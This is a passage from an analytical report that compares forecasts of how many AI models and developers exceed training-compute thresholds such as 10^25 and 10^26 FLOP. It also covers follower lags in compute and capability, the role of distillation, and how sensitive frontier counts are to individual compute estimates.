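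Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023 at thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All 12 actual counts fell within the 90% ranges. For 2023, the median predictions were 54, 22 and 4, and the actual counts were 54, 19 and 4. This is weaker evidence that the forecast ranges will hold than Kumar and Manning claim when they call it considerable. They also used data from those years to fit the model, and in four of the 12 cases the actual count and the entire predicted range were zero.

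### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's forecast, published about a month later, starts from the largest run instead of the total. It estimates that run's compute by multiplying spending on the largest chip cluster by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, this compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030.

Epoch AI then projects how many notable models developers will release each year, a number that rises 18% a year in the median scenario. To estimate those models' training compute, it uses the distribution of compute among models from 2010 to 2024, relative to the largest training run of their time. It adjusts this distribution for the number of models it expects near the largest run, then draws each year's models from it at random and counts the ones above each threshold.

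| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios include a good deal of judgement. In March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for forecasts and chose paths for two of the inputs that roughly matched the average. It also decided that the projected runs would need too much electricity in total in 2030, so it lowered the cost of the largest cluster by a third in the median scenario, from roughly $300 billion, and by half in the aggressive one.

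Epoch AI's back-test was stricter than Kumar and Manning's because it withheld the later data. With data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. The test used a simpler version of the method that extended the trend in training compute directly, so it didn't check the investment projections. An average error of 5 is also large for a threshold like 10^25 FLOP, which only about 20 models passed in 2024.

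The two forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP agree fairly well at first. Kumar and Manning's medians are 7 at the end of 2025 and 24 at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's are about 10 and 30. By the end of 2027 they are far apart, at 47 and 80. One reason is that Kumar and Manning hold the number of models per band constant, while Epoch AI assumes the number of notable models grows every year. The early agreement is weak support for either forecast, since both extrapolate from the same database.

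### What the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts cover only notable models, so they are too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest run. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate, so a forecast based on those 84 would miss about three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI thinks its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the largest run. By late 2026, 10^25 FLOP was approaching that range.

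The bias at 10^25 is probably smaller than that, however. Any model that cost more than $1 million to train counts as notable, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, so every model above that threshold should qualify on cost alone. A run of 10^23 costs about $140,000, so small models must qualify some other way. If a model of 10^25 is missing from the data, the more likely reason is that its compute is unknown. This has become more common as leading developers publish less, and Epoch AI suspects that it helps explain why the number of notable models with a known compute figure has fallen slightly since 2021.

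Neither forecast covers the number of developers. Epoch AI lists forecasting that number as future work, because it would show how competitive AI development is likely to become. The ratio of models to developers allows only a rough conversion. If the ratio had stayed at 2.8, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models at the end of 2026 would mean about 28 developers above 10^25 FLOP. If it had kept rising at its earlier pace, to about 4.5, there would be about 17.

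The closest comparison for 10^26 at the end of 2026, 22 months after Grok-3, is 10^25 at the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. There were 1.9 models per developer above 10^25 then. At that ratio, the median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 would mean about 13 developers, but only three have a published estimate above 10^26. Thirteen is also nearly as many as the 14 organizations identified earlier as having enough chips for such a run, and several of those mainly rent chips to others. If the forecast is right, most of the models must come from a handful of companies.

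### The forecasts and the record in late 2026

Six models are known or likely to be above 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that threshold, GPT-6 Astra's chip count puts it there too, and Anthropic's statement implies at least one more model from 2026. Six is far below the medians of 24 and 30, and below both Epoch AI's conservative figure of 10 and the low end of Kumar and Manning's range, 12.

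The known count is a minimum, so it can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. Showing that a forecast was too high takes evidence about runs that stayed below the threshold, which companies almost never publish. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 could still have used more than 10^26. The main exception is Anthropic's disclosure, which suggests that a company with over a million H100-equivalents released mostly models below the threshold in 2026, a year in which Kumar and Manning's median forecast requires 17 new models above it.

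The growth in compute that the forecasts assumed did happen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a little faster than the 2.25-fold growth Dean forecast for the total stock of computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025 and Anthropic's 5.7-fold, both faster than the 4.1-fold growth Kumar and Manning assumed for all AI work.

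The assumption that 40% of compute goes to training released models looks weaker. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. If experiments took most of that, as they did in 2024, the final training runs got less than a quarter of its compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that developers need such experiments before they commit to a long and costly run. Halving the 40% share would halve the largest run and remove 0.3 of a band, or about 4.5 models a year. The median number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would then be about 15 instead of 24.

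Together with Anthropic's disclosure, this suggests that the actual number of models above 10^26 FLOP is below both medians and perhaps not far from Epoch AI's conservative figure of 10. This is a judgement, and the medians could still be right if Google and OpenAI trained most of their 2026 models above that threshold.

The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 are almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025. This is not a real test of their figures, because they already knew of about 30 such models when they published.

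An official count could come from the European Union. According to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The article also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with "systemic risk", while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Such a list would be better evidence than benchmark scores, but it wouldn't be an exact count of models above 10^25, because the Commission can also add models for reasons other than compute. Kumar and Manning also note that the rules don't apply to models available only outside the EU, as some Chinese models are.

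The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission hasn't identified the developers that received the requests about safety. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies, but it chose them because they hadn't published summaries of their training data, so that number isn't a count of developers above 10^25 FLOP.

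## How long followers take to reach a given scale

Inflection AI announced Inflection-2 eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the second developer to reach 10^25 FLOP had a follower lag of eight months. The same calculation works for any developer whose model has a compute estimate and a release date. The table shows the lags at three scales, counting from GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok-3 and ending in December 2026.

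| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok-3, February 2025 |
| Second developer | Google was already there | 8 months (Inflection AI) | same month (OpenAI) |
| Third developer | DeepMind was already there | 9 months (Google DeepMind) | 3 months (Anthropic, speculative) |
| Fifth developer | at most 24 months | 10 or 11 months | unknown after 22 months |
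| Tenth developer | at most 47 months | 16 to 21 months | unknown after 22 months |

The middle column has the best evidence. Mistral passed 10^25 in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4, and was the fifth developer to do so unless Saudi Aramco or ByteDance passed it earlier. The Aramco and ByteDance models have a release year but no month, so the tenth developer could have passed the threshold at any time from July to December 2024. Estimates close to the threshold affect the lags more than the missing months do. If we drop the five developers whose first qualifying model is within 25% of 10^25, the second developer's lag rises only from 8 months to 9, but the fifth developer's rises from 11 to about 16.

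GPT-3 is an awkward starting point for timing followers at 10^23 FLOP because it wasn't the first model to reach that scale. According to Rahman and colleagues, DeepMind's Go-playing systems reached it in 2017, and Google's chatbot Meena did so in 2020, before GPT-3. Counting from the Go systems, OpenAI was the third developer and took about three years. AI21 Labs followed with Jurassic-1 in 2021 and Meta with OPT-175B in May 2022, so at least five developers had reached 10^23 FLOP within 24 months of GPT-3. By April 2024, more than ten had. These times are upper limits, since the article names only some of the developers and dates few of their models.

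At 10^26, OpenAI comes second only because of Epoch AI's upward revision for GPT-4.5. Without it, Anthropic would be second, three months after Grok-3.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

The time to reach a given scale has probably shortened for the first few followers. Four months after GPT-4, no other developer had a known model above 10^25 FLOP. Three months after Grok-3, two others had a model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, although a run of that size costs ten times as much. The third developer was nine months behind the first at 10^25 and, if the speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right, three months behind at 10^26.

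Data on later followers are incomplete because Epoch AI's list of large models stops in about mid-2025, only a few months after Grok-3's release. Eleven developers had passed 10^25 within 22 months of GPT-4. Three are known to have passed 10^26 within 22 months of Grok-3, but nobody has searched for others as thoroughly. If Google and Meta have both passed 10^26, as seems likely, at least five developers have now done so, though the date the fifth passed it is unknown.

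Models accumulated at about the same speed above 10^23 as above 10^25, even though the higher threshold requires a hundred times as much compute. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models above 10^23 by the end of March 2024, 42 of them from 2023 and 21 from 2022. That means between 25 and 39 had been released by the end of 2022, 31 months after GPT-3. Epoch AI's list has 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, 27 months after GPT-4. However, the search for models above 10^23 covered news in 15 languages besides English, while the search for models above 10^25 relied mainly on a few large companies and on leaderboards.

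### Release dates and hidden runs

All these lags run from one release to another, but developers finish training some time before they release a model. The lag between the runs themselves is:

training lag = release lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

The time between the end of training and release can make a follower's release lag differ from its training lag. If a leader tests a model for six months and a follower releases its own after one, a release lag of ten months means a training lag of 15. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that there is such a gap between the United States and China, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release quickly. Its author personally estimates that this adds two months to the American lead. The wait before release also makes it uncertain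 whether xAI or OpenAI reached 10^26 first, because Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 came out in the same month.

Undisclosed runs can bias the lag in either direction. If a follower doesn't disclose its first run at a given scale, its lag looks too long or the follower is missing from the data. If the leader doesn't disclose its first run, the lag is measured from too late a date, so every follower's lag looks too short. At 10^26, undisclosed follower runs are probably the bigger problem, because the companies most likely to be missing are followers with plenty of chips.

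### American, Chinese, European and open-weight followers

The next table groups the followers. The open-weight row covers models whose parameters anyone can download, and it overlaps with the other rows. The country rows exclude Google DeepMind, which is both British and American.

| Group | 10^25 FLOP (from March 2023) | 10^26 FLOP (from February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8, 12, 15, 16 and 17 months | same month, then 3 months |
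| China | 10 months, 10 to 21 months, and 25 months | no published estimate |
| Europe | 11 months (Mistral) | no published estimate |
| Open-weight | 15 months (Nvidia), 16 months (Meta) | no published estimate |

Chinese developers were not clearly slower than American ones to reach 10^25 FLOP. Zhipu AI reached it in January 2024, before Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta or xAI. The median American follower took 15 months, and ByteDance, the middle one of the three Chinese companies, took between 10 and 21 months. Mistral is the only European company, and the estimate for its first model to pass the threshold is barely above it. Epoch AI puts a later model, Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it more likely that Mistral has passed the threshold.

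Two American developers reached 10^26 FLOP within three months of Grok-3, if the estimates are right, but no Chinese or European developer has a published estimate that high. In mid-2025, the largest Chinese training run with compute estimated from model size and training data was ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had passed that level in December 2023, so Chinese developers were about 18 months behind in compute. Kyle Chan testified to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, are constrained by compute because of American export controls and limited capital.

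Chinese models above 10^26 may exist, though none is known. The White House has asserted that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was trained on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, according to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nobody has published a compute figure that would settle whether Kimi K3 passed 10^26.

The record for open-weight models goes back further. OPT-175B, the first open-weight model at 10^23, came out 24 months after GPT-3. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, the first at 10^25, came out 15 months after GPT-4. The shorter lag depended on two rich companies releasing their models openly, which they could stop doing. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth for a closed model, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

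How early a developer reaches one scale also poorly predicts how early it reaches the next. xAI was the last American company on the list to reach 10^25, in August 2024, but six months later it released the first model above 10^26.

### The lag in capability

A follower can match a rival's model without using as much compute. The capability lag is the time between the leader's release of a model and the follower's first model that performs as well. It is much shorter than the compute lag.

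Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index from January to May 2026. In a separate analysis, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, found in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier; the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). IFP estimates a lag of about eight months for both Chinese and open-weight models. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus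 5.5.

These figures come from different tests, and most are within a few months of one another. The compute lags are at least twice as long, at 15 months for open-weight models at 10^25 and about 18 months for Chinese developers in mid-2025. Epoch AI reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that the gap in training compute has grown for both groups, though not dramatically, while open models' capability lag has stayed roughly constant.

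DeepSeek-R1, for example, came close to o1, the first reasoning model, on some benchmarks a few months after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. R1 is below 10^25 FLOP, so it doesn't appear in the count for that fixed threshold.

Epoch AI inferred some compute figures from benchmark scores, including the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. A compute lag based on such a figure is a capability lag converted to FLOP, so it can't be used to test whether compute and capability lags differ. The comparisons here use ByteDance's and Nvidia's figures, which come from model size and data.

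### What a compute advantage is worth in months

IFP made the best-known attempt to connect the two lags. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* both describe it, but IFP's 2026 report has somewhat different numbers.

| | As ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours describe the estimate | IFP's own 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| US compute advantage | about 16-fold | about 10-fold |
| Lead without distillation | about 13 months | about 15 months (8 plus 7) |
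| What distillation takes away | about 6.5 months | about 7 months |
| Actual lead | about 6.5 months | about 8 months |

The two versions may differ partly because they compare different things. ChinaTalk describes the 16-fold figure as the compute of the top American laboratories against that of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad, while the report compares the two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10% in China. That gives a still lower ratio of about seven, but it counts chips by where they are installed, not by who uses them. None of the three ratios compares two training runs.

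The conversion into months is harder to check. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the lag formula gives 21 months for a 16-fold gap in compute, not 13. A 13-month lag requires the leader's progress to be worth about a 13-fold increase in compute each year. That would make sense if the estimate includes better algorithms as well as more chips, since fivefold growth in compute times a 2.6-fold gain in efficiency is 13-fold. The report's figures, a tenfold advantage and 15 months, imply only about 6.3-fold a year. The two versions therefore differ by a factor of two in the yearly rate of progress they imply, and the months in both should be read as rough.

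### Efficiency and distillation

The arithmetic shows why better algorithms shorten the capability lag and leave the compute lag alone. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor e each year for everybody. A given amount of compute then buys more capability every year, so the frontier of capability advances by g × e a year instead of g, and it passed the follower's present level more recently. Suppose also that distillation gives the follower alone an advantage worth d times its compute. For a compute gap of r:

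capability lag = ln(r/d) / ln(g × e)

The table uses growth of 5 times a year, an efficiency gain of 3 times a year, and d = 4, because 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to having four times as many chips.

| Compute gap | Compute lag | With shared efficiency gains | With distillation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 15 months | 9 months | 2 to 3 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months | 4 months |
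| 16 times | 21 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The last row is close to the second-hand version of IFP's estimate but does not independently support it. Because four is the square root of 16, a fourfold advantage always halves a lag caused by a 16-fold gap, so the fourfold value is the same estimate in another form.

Neither factor makes a follower reach 10^26 FLOP sooner, because that still takes 10^26 operations. They could delay it, because a company that can match last year's best model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has less reason to pay for more.

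The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) defines distillation as prompting one model and training another on its responses. A developer can choose prompts that target a particular skill, such as coding. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months (Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*).

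Copying saves so much compute because reinforcement learning uses a lot of it. American firms now use more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the same article. A model that learns by trial and error makes many failed attempts for each useful one, and a follower can skip most of the failures by copying the successes. In one experiment, researchers trained smaller models on about 800,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that data takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the size-and-data formula. That is 13,000 times less than 10^25, too little to affect a count based on compute.

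Distillation works less well when the student is very small. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, but a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI doubts that a model could match the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size. IFP concludes that a developer short of compute gains less from distillation, because it can't train a student big enough to learn what the teacher can do. The compute lag therefore still limits how far the capability lag can shrink.

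Estimates of how much distillation shortens the lag differ. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, thinks that the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it, which is compatible with a factor of four. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the real gains come from the developer's own reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its author works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distills. IFP's estimate relies on scarce evidence, chiefly DeepSeek's R1 experiments, and the seven-month figure in its report comes from the US industry, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

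ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, to "distillation" because followers can also buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that already work, or hire people who know them. Epoch AI agrees that this happens but points out that leaders read the followers' papers too.

### Does efficiency help the followers or the leaders?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that cheaper chips and better algorithms spread existing AI capabilities to more organizations while helping the leaders stay ahead. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more organizations can afford it, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also let everyone get more performance from a fixed budget, which they call the performance effect. The organizations with the biggest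 budgets use this to reach capabilities that nobody else has.

Suppose a leader has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and a follower has trained one with 10^25. Each year, training efficiency triples for both, the follower's compute triples and the leader's compute grows fivefold. The follower matches the leader's original model after about 13 months, compared with 25 months without the efficiency gains. But in the first year, the follower's compute, adjusted for efficiency, grows ninefold and the leader's grows fifteenfold, so the gap between them widens from 10-fold to almost 17-fold.

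The measured lags support both parts of Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument. Followers reach old capabilities with much less compute than the pioneers used, and sooner than they reach the old scale, but they have not caught up with the leaders. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese lag has never fallen below four months. Epoch AI adds that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the organizations with the most compute. It also notes that some innovations give bigger gains at larger scale, which would favour the leaders more than the argument requires.

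Efficiency gains shared by everyone don't fully explain the lags. They would leave a follower with a tenfold compute gap about 10 months behind, but most measured lags are between four and eight months. The UK's figures also show the lag shortening between 2025 and 2026, though nothing suggests that the compute gap was closing. Something must be helping followers more than leaders, and distillation is the obvious candidate. Heim himself allowed for this kind of catching up in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025). He argued that the United States can't count on preventing parity between individual models, and that its real advantage is having enough compute to deploy AI across the economy.

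Recent restrictions may show how much of the catching up depends on distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90 to 99% cut in the data that distillers collect. If copying shortens the Chinese capability lag by six or seven months, the lag should grow noticeably over the next year or so. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could reach nine months. Any change will be hard to attribute to these restrictions, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

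## How many developers are close to the largest run

Eleven developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and that total cannot fall, but the number of developers near the largest run can drop within weeks, as it did in February 2025. Published figures for both the frontier and fixed thresholds give the number of models, so counting developers near the frontier requires identifying which company developed each model.

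### Models near the largest run

For each year from 2020 to 2023, Kumar and Manning counted the new models within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest run (factors of about 3, 10 and 32). They left out DeepMind's Go-playing systems as outliers, then forecast the same three counts for 2025 to 2028. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest values across the four yearly 90% ranges.

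| Distance from the largest run | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Median forecast per year, 2025–2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| Within a factor of 32 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 20–24 | 11–55 |

Over the four years, 17 models were within a factor of 3 of the largest run's compute, 36 were 3 to 10 times smaller, and 24 were 10 to 32 times smaller. The forecast instead puts about seven models in each of these ranges, so it may overstate how many will be very close to the largest run.

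At most seven of the 19 models counted for 2021 were within a factor of ten of that year's largest run. By Kumar and Manning's figures, three models passed 10^24 FLOP that year and seven passed 10^23, and any model within a factor of ten of a run above 10^24 must itself be above 10^23. The other 12 or more must have qualified against an earlier, smaller record, such as GPT-3. The yearly total includes models that were near the record when they were released, even if a much larger run followed later that year.

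In Kumar and Manning's method, the number of models near the top depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute, and they draw that share from the same distribution for every year from 2025 to 2028. The steadiness of their forecast is therefore less informative than it looks, though they present it as a result and suggest that regulators may like a threshold that catches about the same number of models every year. When they applied the method to 2020 to 2023, the medians were 12, 9, 9 and 9. The rise to about 15 in the forecast years comes mostly from the extra weight they gave to small shares in those years.

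Their median for 2024 is 31, twice as high as for any later year. They set that year's largest run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, their figure for GPT-4o. Because that was only about a tenth of all the training compute they counted, there was room for many models close to it in size.

### Why Epoch AI's figures are lower

Epoch AI found a median of three models a year trained with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far. In its median scenario, that number grows 11% a year to reach 11 in 2030, and in its low scenario it stays at three. In the high scenario, 18% of all notable models pass the 10% threshold, which gives 56 in 2030. The table's figures for earlier years are calculated back from 2030 using each scenario's growth rate.

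| Models within a factor of ten | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, median | 15 | 16 | 15 | no forecast |
| Epoch AI, low | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, median | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Epoch AI, high | 23 | 29 | 36 | 56 |

Both studies use Epoch AI's database, but Epoch AI's history starts in 2010 and Kumar and Manning's published counts start in 2020. This difference alone can explain Epoch AI's low median. A median of three over 15 years means that at least eight years had three models or fewer. All eight could fall between 2010 and 2019, when few organizations trained large models, and the counts for 2020 to 2023 could still be as high as Kumar and Manning found.

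The choice of largest run may also matter. DeepMind's Go systems held the record from 2017, and if Epoch AI included them, hardly any model from 2018 or 2019 would have come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI doesn't mention removing them for this forecast, although it removed them in its study of compute growth. The effect would fade after 2020, when language models reached the same scale. Epoch AI also merges models built on the same base, but Kumar and Manning don't describe doing this.

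The studies also differ in how they remove the growth trend. Kumar and Manning compare each year's models with that year's largest. Epoch AI fits one trend line through all models from 2010 to 2024, measures how far each model is above or below it, and scales the results so that the highest equals one. A single exceptional run therefore sets the top of the scale for all 15 years, and the largest run of an ordinary year falls well short of it. Epoch AI uses this method for its general distribution of model sizes but sets the number near the top separately, so the trend line can't directly explain the lower count.

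These differences don't fully explain the disagreement about recent years. Epoch AI's growth rate implies four or five models a year for 2020 to 2023, while Kumar and Manning counted between 7 and 19. Epoch AI calls its historical trend weak and says the high scenario fits the rapid rise from 2019 to 2024 better.

As a separate check, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes 14 models from 2024 with compute estimates. All 14 used at least a fifth as much compute as the largest run up to then, Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The 11% trend gives six for that year, so the median scenario was too low, assuming most of the 14 are in the notable-models database. In the first half of 2025, five new models had estimates within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and another five without estimates might have qualified. Five to ten in half a year is consistent with either forecast.

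The two estimates are closer by 2030. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run uses about one-fifth of that year's total training compute. Kumar and Manning's method gives a count of roughly 2.8 divided by that share, or about 14 models, compared with Epoch AI's 11.

### The developers by name

For each year, the next table compares every developer's largest finished run with the largest run by anyone. It uses published compute estimates, except for GPT-6 Astra, which has none, so its figure is the rough middle of the range estimated from its chip count.

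| End of year | Largest run (FLOP) | Within a factor of three | Between three and ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Inflection AI | 3 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Zhipu AI, xAI, ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia | Saudi Aramco, Inflection AI, Alibaba, 01.AI | 13 |
| 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | xAI, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 4 |
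| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, about 10^27 | OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic | 3 |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 are minimums because the relative threshold in both years was 5 × 10^24, while Epoch AI's list starts at 10^25 and misses developers between the two. The table includes Alibaba because of Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24, and the Chinese startup 01.AI because Epoch AI describes its Yi Lightning model as just under 10^25. Whether Zhipu AI is within a factor of three of the largest run depends on an estimate from benchmark scores. Without that estimate, Zhipu's largest run would be 1.2 × 10^25, about a quarter of Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

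Most of the drop after 2024 happened in one month. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had held the record since December 2023, and other developers moved closer to it during 2024. In February 2025, xAI and OpenAI released Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, which raised the record to between 4 and 4.6 × 10^26, depending on which version of the estimates is right. The threshold rose to at least 4 × 10^25, and the frontier count fell from at least 13 to three (xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), although none of the companies that dropped out had trained a smaller model than before. Meta missed the threshold by only 5%, with 3.8 × 10^25, and Anthropic missed it by 10%.

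Google and Meta are the doubtful cases for 2025. On published estimates, Google qualifies only because Gemini 1.0 Ultra used exactly a tenth as much training compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the later Gemini 1.5 Pro used less, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro have no compute figure. But Google had ample chips for larger runs, so it is more likely to qualify than these estimates suggest. Meta's largest finished run used about a thirteenth as much compute as Grok 4. Llama 4 Behemoth would have used just enough to qualify, but Meta was still training it in mid-2025.

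The total for 2026 is almost certainly too low. It includes Anthropic because of Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, and excludes Google because Gemini 2.0 Pro and its successors have no published compute estimate. Forecasting AI Futures looked for reliable compute figures for recent models and found none. The available figures are guesses based on chip supplies. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud each used about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak. This gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or about half that if the developers trained on H100s in 16-bit.

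If the guess is close, Anthropic is within a factor of three of Astra. Google probably belongs in the count too, and Meta possibly does, which would make four or five developers at the end of 2026. No Chinese or European developer has a published estimate within a factor of ten of Astra. ByteDance's largest is about a fortieth of 10^27, and Mistral's is about a fiftieth.

Forecasts of the number of models near the frontier also give rough numbers of developers. Epoch AI's low scenario has three such models each year and assumes that only one or two developers keep up the necessary spending. In the first half of 2025, the ten models that were or might have been near the frontier came from five developers, an average of two each. At that rate, Epoch AI's median forecast of seven models for 2026 implies three or four developers, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of 15 implies seven or eight.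 The developers identified so far fit Epoch AI's forecast better.

The number of models per developer may fall if companies reuse their base models for longer. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, another LessWrong comment, suggests that Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.8 on the same pre-training run as Opus 4.0. If so, the two would count as a single model under Epoch AI's rule.

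### How much depends on one estimate

The frontier count for 2025 depends heavily on the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on vague public statements by xAI, and it has revised its GPT-4.5 estimate by a factor of about six. The next table shows how the count at the end of 2025 would change if Grok 4 had used two or three times as much compute as estimated, for each version of the GPT-4.5 estimate, with the other developers' figures held fixed.

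| Grok 4 (FLOP) | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^26: within ten | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^26: within three | GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25: within ten | GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10^27 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The number of developers within a factor of ten of the largest run ranges from two to four, depending only on the compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Google drops out if Grok 4 used even slightly more compute than estimated. In the bottom row, Anthropic is exactly at the threshold. If Grok 4 used 10^27 FLOP and the lower figure for GPT-4.5 is correct, OpenAI drops out too. That would leave only xAI and Anthropic in the frontier count, in a year when OpenAI released several of the highest-scoring models.

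Epoch AI labels an estimate in its database "confident" if it thinks the estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 10 can't establish whether one developer is within a factor of 10 of another.

Overestimating Grok 4's compute would matter less than underestimating it. The second-largest run is close in size, which limits how far the threshold can fall, but nothing limits how far it can rise. If Grok 4 had used only a third of the estimated compute, GPT-4.5 would be the largest run at 4 × 10^26. The same four developers would be within a factor of ten of it, and Anthropic would also be within a factor of three.

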